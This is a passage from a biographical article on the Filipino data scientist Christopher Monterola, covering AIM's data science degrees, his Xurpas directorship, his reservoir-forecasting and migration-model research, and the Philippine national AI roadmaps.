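AIM has since added a doctorate and a bachelor's degree to its data science teaching. CEO Insights Asia (2024) described the bachelor's programme as AIM's first at undergraduate level. Students take a combined course in data science and business, and graduates receive diplomas from both AIM and the University of Houston. The directors below are those listed in July 2026 in AIM's faculty roster, *Learn from the Leading Experts*.

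| Degree | Start | Director in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Master's in entrepreneurship | By 2017 | Enrique Pablo Caeg |
| Master's in innovation and business | By 2017 | Rafael Camus |
| Master's in data science | Between 2017 and 2019 | Christian Alis |
| Bachelor's in data science and business administration | Announced by May 2024 | Benjur Emmanuel Borja |
| Doctorate in data science | By February 2026 | Christopher Monterola |
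| Master's in AI and data analytics | By July 2026 | Rogemar Mamon |

AIM calls its doctorate in data science the first in the Philippines and one of few in Asia. In a country short of data scientists, a doctorate is useful because it can train people to teach future master's students. Legara told Asian Scientist Magazine that many countries without a mature scientific culture lack research mentors.

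### Election to the national academy

The National Academy of Science and Technology elected Monterola an academician in 2020, a rank held for life. His doctorate is in physics, but the academy placed him in its social sciences division. In its citation, in *Monterola, Christopher P*, the academy credits him with pioneering the use of data science in social research, and with designing and leading the country's first data science programme. It also credits him with research that advanced evidence-based policy, and with collaborative work on smart transport systems.

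Less than three years after Monterola arrived at AIM, the academy honoured him for applied research and for building a programme. It did not mention the neural networks that solved equations of motion or the sandpile models, although they had taken up much of his career. Legara shares the credit for the programme, which she directed while Monterola headed the school it belonged to. The academy named her an Outstanding Young Scientist in the same year.

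### The Xurpas board and other posts

Monterola has also had a commercial interest in AI through Xurpas, a technology company listed on the Philippine Stock Exchange. He joined its board on 14 November 2022, according to the investor site Zonebourse. He was an independent director, a board member without a management job who is supposed to protect the interests of all shareholders. The site lists his holding as one million shares, or 0.04 per cent of the company, worth about US$4,330 in April 2024.

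The stake was small, but the company's business overlapped with his public role. Xurpas had set up an AI and data science unit by January 2024. Its chief technology officer told The Philippine Star's *Xurpas aims to become top AI enabler in Philippines* (2024) that he wanted it to become the country's top partner for businesses adopting AI, and that Philippine companies needed to catch up. A director of such a company benefits if more businesses take that advice, which is relevant when weighing what Monterola said in those years about the need for AI. He has other commercial ties too. Asian Scientist Magazine's undated profile, *Christopher P. Monterola*, describes him as a technical adviser on AI to various enterprises.

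Monterola seems to have left the Xurpas board by the end of 2025. AIM's laboratory page still listed the seat in February 2026, but *Xurpas Management*, a page on another investor site, Simply Wall St, did not include him among the directors in December 2025. It showed two independent directors with less than a year on the board. One was Jack Madrid, head of the country's outsourcing industry association, who was appointed on 11 February 2025, according to a regulatory filing cited in BusinessWorld's *IBPAP's Jack Madrid joins Xurpas board*. The investor sites are weaker evidence than a filing that names Monterola, and the date of his departure is uncertain.

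AIM's laboratory page also lists several undated roles outside the institute that appear to be unpaid or advisory. It describes him as a trustee of the Unilab Foundation, a member of the Center for Integrated STEM's international advisory board, and a senior adviser for the national development plan that runs to 2028. It also lists him as a member of the vocational education and lifelong learning committee of EDCOM II, a congressional commission on education. The page still includes his former seat at Xurpas, so some of these roles may also have ended.

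In August 2026, AIM listed Monterola as a professor, holder of the Aboitiz Chair in Data Science, head of ASITE, executive managing director of ACCeSs and director of the doctoral programme in data science. Legara was on leave from the faculty by July that year.

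## Applied research and the national AI roadmap, 2018–2026

In 2019, the reservoirs that supply Metro Manila fell so low that utilities cut service in daily rotation and residents had to queue for water. The shortage led Monterola and his colleagues at ACCeSs, the AIM laboratory he runs, to study how far ahead anyone could forecast the level of the main reservoir.

### Forecasting the Angat reservoir

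Angat Dam, in Bulacan province, supplies about 90 per cent of the capital's drinking water. It also irrigates 31,000 hectares of farmland, generates power and controls floods. *Forecasting Reservoir Water Levels Using Deep Neural Networks* (Ibañez, Dajac and colleagues, 2021) compared six ways of predicting the dam's water level. Monterola was the corresponding author. Another of the six authors worked for Manila Water, the utility that provided the data. The science department, DOST, paid for the research.

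The team combined daily water levels from January 2001 to April 2021 with daily rainfall, releases of water for irrigation, and the Oceanic Niño Index, a monthly measure of Pacific sea temperatures that tracks El Niño.

Two of the six methods are simple baselines that a more complicated model must beat to be worth running. "Persistence" predicts that the level will stay where it is today, and the "seasonal mean" is the average for the same date in earlier years. The team also tried ARIMA, a standard statistical method that uses a linear formula to predict from recent values and errors, and gradient boosting, which builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The last two methods were deep neural networks. One used only past water levels, and the other also used the rainfall, irrigation and climate data.

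The first half of each network processes the past 365 days in order and keeps a memory, a set of numbers that it updates with each day. Adjustable "gates" control how much of the old memory stays and how much new information enters. The second half starts from the final memory and forecasts each coming day, with the calendar date as its only other input. The team represented each date as a point on a circle, so that 31 December lies next to 1 January.

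To test the methods, the team held back the data from January 2018 onwards, a period that includes the 2019 shortage. It made a forecast, measured the error, added one more day to the training data and repeated the process, so no forecast used information from its own future. The average errors, in metres, were:

| Method | 1 day ahead | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.29 | 3.34 | 8.39 | 13.41 |
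| Seasonal mean | 8.09 | 8.14 | 8.21 | 8.47 |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 3.38 | 7.93 | 11.43 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.26 | 3.06 | 6.21 | 7.34 |
| Network, levels only | 0.20 | 2.94 | 5.37 | 7.11 |
| Network, all data | 0.24 | 2.89 | 5.10 | 6.65 |

A network had the smallest error at every horizon, but its advantage varied. At 30 days, the better network's error was only 14 per cent lower than that of persistence. At 90 days its error was 38 per cent lower than the better baseline's, and at 180 days it was 21 per cent lower. The networks therefore helped most at about three months, when today's level is no longer a good forecast by itself but still provides information that a seasonal average lacks.

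An average error of 6.65 metres at six months is still large, because the usable water spans only a few tens of metres. The error is only 3.6 per cent of the water level because engineers measure the level from the sea rather than from the bottom of the usable water. The evidence for six-month forecasts is also limited, because the test period contains fewer than seven separate half-years.

At 90 and 180 days, the network did better with rainfall and irrigation alone than when the climate index was added. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because they were small and the team compared the combinations on the same test years. Ibañez and colleagues recommended studying which variables really affect the level, and Monterola co-wrote a paper on causes within a dam system the following year.

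Tejada (2024) later modelled the Angat level with a seasonal form of ARIMA and reported an average error of 3.45 metres. Forecast errors depend heavily on how far ahead the forecast is, so this result doesn't prove that the simpler method is better.

The six-month forecast matters most to a water utility. Philippine utilities need at least that much notice to prepare for the dry season, when reservoirs are lowest. Manila Water's planners prepare a plan for sharing and saving water at each of several possible reservoir levels. A forecast with a range can help them judge which plans they are likely to need, but an error of several metres makes it a poor basis for deciding when to start rationing. Forecasts of a week to a month give dam operators time to schedule releases before a typhoon. The networks were most accurate one day ahead, but forecasts that short are of little use in running a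 utility.

Water agencies cannot yet use the network to compare decisions, such as releasing less water to farms in January, because it does not take planned releases as an input. Ibañez and colleagues suggested adding this input. They wanted agencies to adopt the method, but they tested it on past data, not in use at the dam.

### Predicting where people move

The laboratory also reworked an existing formula for migration, the radiation model, which Filippo Simini and colleagues published in 2012. Let m be the population of the home town and n that of a possible destination. Draw a circle around the home town that just reaches the destination, and let s be the number of people inside it, leaving out both towns. Of all the people who leave home, the share who go to that destination is

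m·n / ((m + s)(m + n + s)).

If both towns have 100 people and another 200 live between them, the share is 10,000 / (300 × 400), which is 1/12 or about 8 per cent. If nobody lived between them, the share would be one half.

The formula follows from a simple model of job hunting. Suppose there is one job of random quality for every resident, and a person who leaves goes to the nearest place with a job better than the best one at home. The chance that home has the best of the 300 jobs at home and in between is 100/300, and in that case the person looks further. The chance that home has the best of all 400 jobs, including those at the destination, is 100/400. The person goes to the destination when home has the best of the 300 jobs but not of all 400, and the chance of that is 1/3 − 1/4, which is again 1/12.

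Alis, Legara and Monterola (2021) argued in *Generalized radiation model for human migration* that population is a poor stand-in for opportunity in developing countries, where a crowded city may have fewer opportunities per person, and that people also move for a better quality of life. They kept the formula but replaced each population with an "urbanization index", a weighted sum of a town's features, which can include its population, population density and numbers of offices, schools, leisure places and other amenities. In the example above, raising a destination's index from 100 to 200 would increase the share of those who leave that it attracts from 8 to 13 per cent.

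The team knew of no data on migration flows within the Philippines, so it tested the model on population data. It fitted the weights to population changes in 1,627 cities and municipalities between the 2007 and 2010 censuses. It then forecast each place's 2015 population from births, deaths and predicted moves.

The best version differed from the 2015 figures by 6.02 per cent on average. This error was 10.3 per cent lower than the original radiation model's, which must therefore have been about 6.7 per cent. Replacing population with population density, a much simpler change, achieved more than half of the improvement. The best version needed only the total number of amenities in each town, and separating them by type made no significant difference.

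The result is somewhat optimistic because the team compared 61 configurations on the 2015 figures and used actual birth and death rates, which a forecaster would not have. Alis and colleagues acknowledge that their reported errors are the best possible values.

The amenity counts are a bigger problem. They came from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. The team did not trust its coverage for 2007 and 2010, so it estimated the counts for those years from the number of people living within distances of 1 to 50 kilometres, using the relationship between the two in 2015. The model then used these estimates to predict population. Alis and colleagues accept that this seems circular, but argue that machine learning avoids the problem by capturing more complicated relationships. But the estimates contain no record of which schools or offices a town had in 2007. The improvement could come from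 a better description of how people cluster, with amenities adding little.

The study better supports a method of forecasting population than an explanation of why people move. Features related to leisure and tourism had some of the largest weights, but the weights varied so much between training runs that the differences between most pairs of features were not statistically significant.

In 2016, Monterola also studied how amenities affect public transport in Singapore, and he co-wrote a 2022 paper reporting that counting them improves predictions of water consumption. The most recent papers on the Asian Institute of Management's list of his work are from 2024, although he may have published since. One is a search for delayed causal links between weather and air pollution in Baguio, which also works with ACCeSs on urban renewal. Another is a machine-learning study of land use and public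 transport in a developing city.

### The 2021 AI roadmap

The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) launched a national AI roadmap on 5 May 2021. Jenina Ibañez (2021), a BusinessWorld reporter, wrote that the department had developed it with data scientists from ASITE, the AIM school that Monterola heads. Legara wrote on her website that the government had chosen her and Monterola to draw it up. According to DTI (2021), both discussed its contents at the launch. The published plan lists no individual authors, so it is unclear who wrote which parts.

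DTI's *National AI Strategy* divides the work into four dimensions and 42 tasks, and assigns each task to one or more government agencies:

| Dimension | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Digitisation and infrastructure | 12 | Cheaper internet, open public data |
| Research and development | 15 | Joint projects with companies, help for start-ups, a national research centre |
| Workforce | 12 | Data science in secondary schools, retraining |
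| Regulation | 3 | Simpler business rules, an ethics committee |

DTI limited the plan to narrow AI, meaning programs that each perform a small set of tasks, such as filtering spam or predicting when a factory machine will break down. It described artificial general intelligence, which could learn any intellectual task a person can, as hypothetical. This division suited the AI of early 2021. Eighteen months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write, translate and program with a single model, and the plan offered little guidance on such systems.

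DTI quoted an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that machines could automate 48 per cent of Philippine work, equivalent to 18.2 million jobs. About 6 million of these were in agriculture and related work, 3.4 million in retail and 2.4 million in manufacturing. The estimate covers work that machines could do, not expected layoffs. DTI expected many routine jobs to disappear and new ones to appear in data and AI. Its tasks include identifying vulnerable jobs and retraining workers, but none provides an income for people who lose their work.

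The plan treated outsourcing, such as call centres, mainly as a strength that the country could build on to become a data-processing hub. That assumption looks weaker now. In an opinion article, *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, Ferrer (2026) argues that AI directly threatens the sector by taking over its routine work. Outsourcing employed 1.57 million people in 2023 and contributed 7.4 per cent of GDP.

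Of the three tasks on regulation, one would help small businesses compete and one would make it easier to launch products. Only the third, a committee of academics, human rights lawyers, ethicists and industry experts, deals with misuse of AI. DTI also wanted safeguards for personal data and checks for bias, and suggested drawing on the European Union's requirements for trustworthy AI. It proposed a "regulatory sandbox", where companies could test new products under supervision. The plan contains no penalties for companies that cause harm.

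DTI also held up AIM as an example. It wrote that AIM's master's students had worked on 25 projects with organisations in two years, and that these partners estimated the projects' potential value at US$10 million in 2019 and US$40 million in 2020. It recommended that the government support such work. AIM staff had helped to develop the plan, which is a reason to treat this praise with caution.

### Plans for a national research centre

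The centrepiece was a National Center for AI Research, with full-time scientists, a national store of data, and affordable computing for universities and small businesses. DTI listed A*STAR, the Singapore agency where Monterola and Legara had worked, among its foreign models. It also proposed spending another US$0.8 billion a year (about 38.5 billion pesos) on research and development generally, which would have doubled that spending to 0.4 per cent of GDP.

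At the launch, Monterola said that private companies would run the centre and that its purpose was to make Philippine companies competitive. The written plan assigns five government bodies to build it and does not mention private management, so it is unclear whether he was describing an agreed arrangement.

He also listed ways to measure the roadmap's success: internet speed and reliability, the country's place in the Global Innovation Index, education rankings, labour market efficiency and employment, and the number of new businesses that depend on AI. The last is closest to the plan's purpose, while the others could improve for reasons unrelated to AI. Internet speed, for instance, could rise because a telephone company laid more cable. The written plan also includes an index, missing from his reported list, of whether AI investment saves lives, improves education and benefits regions fairly.

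### The revised roadmap and its rivals

DTI launched a revised roadmap and the Center for AI Research (CAIR) on 3 July 2024. The revision added generative AI and gave more attention to ethics. It kept seven broad goals similar to those of 2021 but cut the number of tasks from 42 to 30, according to the OECD's *National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 (NAISR 2.0)* (2026). The revision also renamed the fourth dimension from "Regulation" to "AI Governance and Ethics".

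The centre began under the trade department rather than private companies. ABS-CBN's *PH sets up first AI hub for training and research* reported that the department's 2024 budget included 350.5 million pesos for the centre, less than 1 per cent of the yearly increase in research spending that the department had proposed in 2021. That increase was meant for research of every kind, but the comparison gives some idea of how modest the centre's initial funding was.

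Legara led CAIR, and Sebastian Ibañez, the first author of the Angat study, was her deputy. DTI (2024) also named four data scientists on the team but did not mention Monterola. No available evidence shows that he worked on the revision or held a post at the centre. He is known to have contributed to the 2021 plan, on which the revision was based, and to have done earlier research with Legara and Ibañez.

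By 2025 Legara and Sebastian Ibañez were running the Education Center for AI Research (E-CAIR) under the education department. *Transforming the Philippine Education Landscape through AI and Data Science* (Ibañez, 2025) listed seven projects, including maps of natural hazards at schools and a tool that screens pupils for stunted growth. It is unclear whether the trade department's centre moved to the education department, closed or continued separately.

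Meanwhile, the science department proposed a separate national AI strategy in April 2025, according to DOST-STII, its information service. In February 2026 it opened the National Artificial Intelligence Center for Research and Innovation as the "institutional backbone" of that strategy, Newsbytes.PH reported in *DOST activates NAICRI to anchor PH national AI strategy* (2026). Franz de Leon, who directs the department's technology institute, said in DOST-ASTI's *DOST Marks First Year of AI Flagship Program with R&D Prototypes* that earlier AI projects had too often depended on temporary funding or particular teams. In September 2026 the information and communications technology department added an eight-year AI infrastructure roadmap, which calls for US$34.4 billion of public and private investment, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT rolls out 8-year AI infra roadmap, eyes $34.4-billion investments*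 (2026).

The 2021 plan had recommended a single AI council of officials, academics and business people to oversee the work. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. created a National Artificial Intelligence Council on 12 November 2026. Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) describes it as a body of government agencies, chaired by the executive secretary, that reports directly to the president. The council will now have to reconcile several plans, including the trade department's roadmap.

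### Monterola's public views on AI

Monterola's few recorded public statements on AI since 2023 concern business. Tabile (2025), in *AI essential for competitiveness*, reported AIM's advice that companies need to adopt AI to remain competitive. On the sidelines of a workshop that September, Monterola said AI should raise returns in sales and marketing, process improvement and innovation. AIM teaches data science and AI to managers and students, so it stands to gain if companies follow that advice.

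Legara had stressed the dangers three months earlier. At a policy forum covered in *AI without rules can harm the public, experts warn*, from the government research institute PIDS, she said that AI without governance exposes people to discrimination, misinformation and exclusion. The two were speaking to different audiences, and a person could hold both views. Ferrer is more sceptical of regulation, arguing that Philippine lawmakers are trying to regulate an AI economy the country does not yet have. Monterola does not appear to have taken a public position on the AI bills or on the threat to outsourcing jobs.
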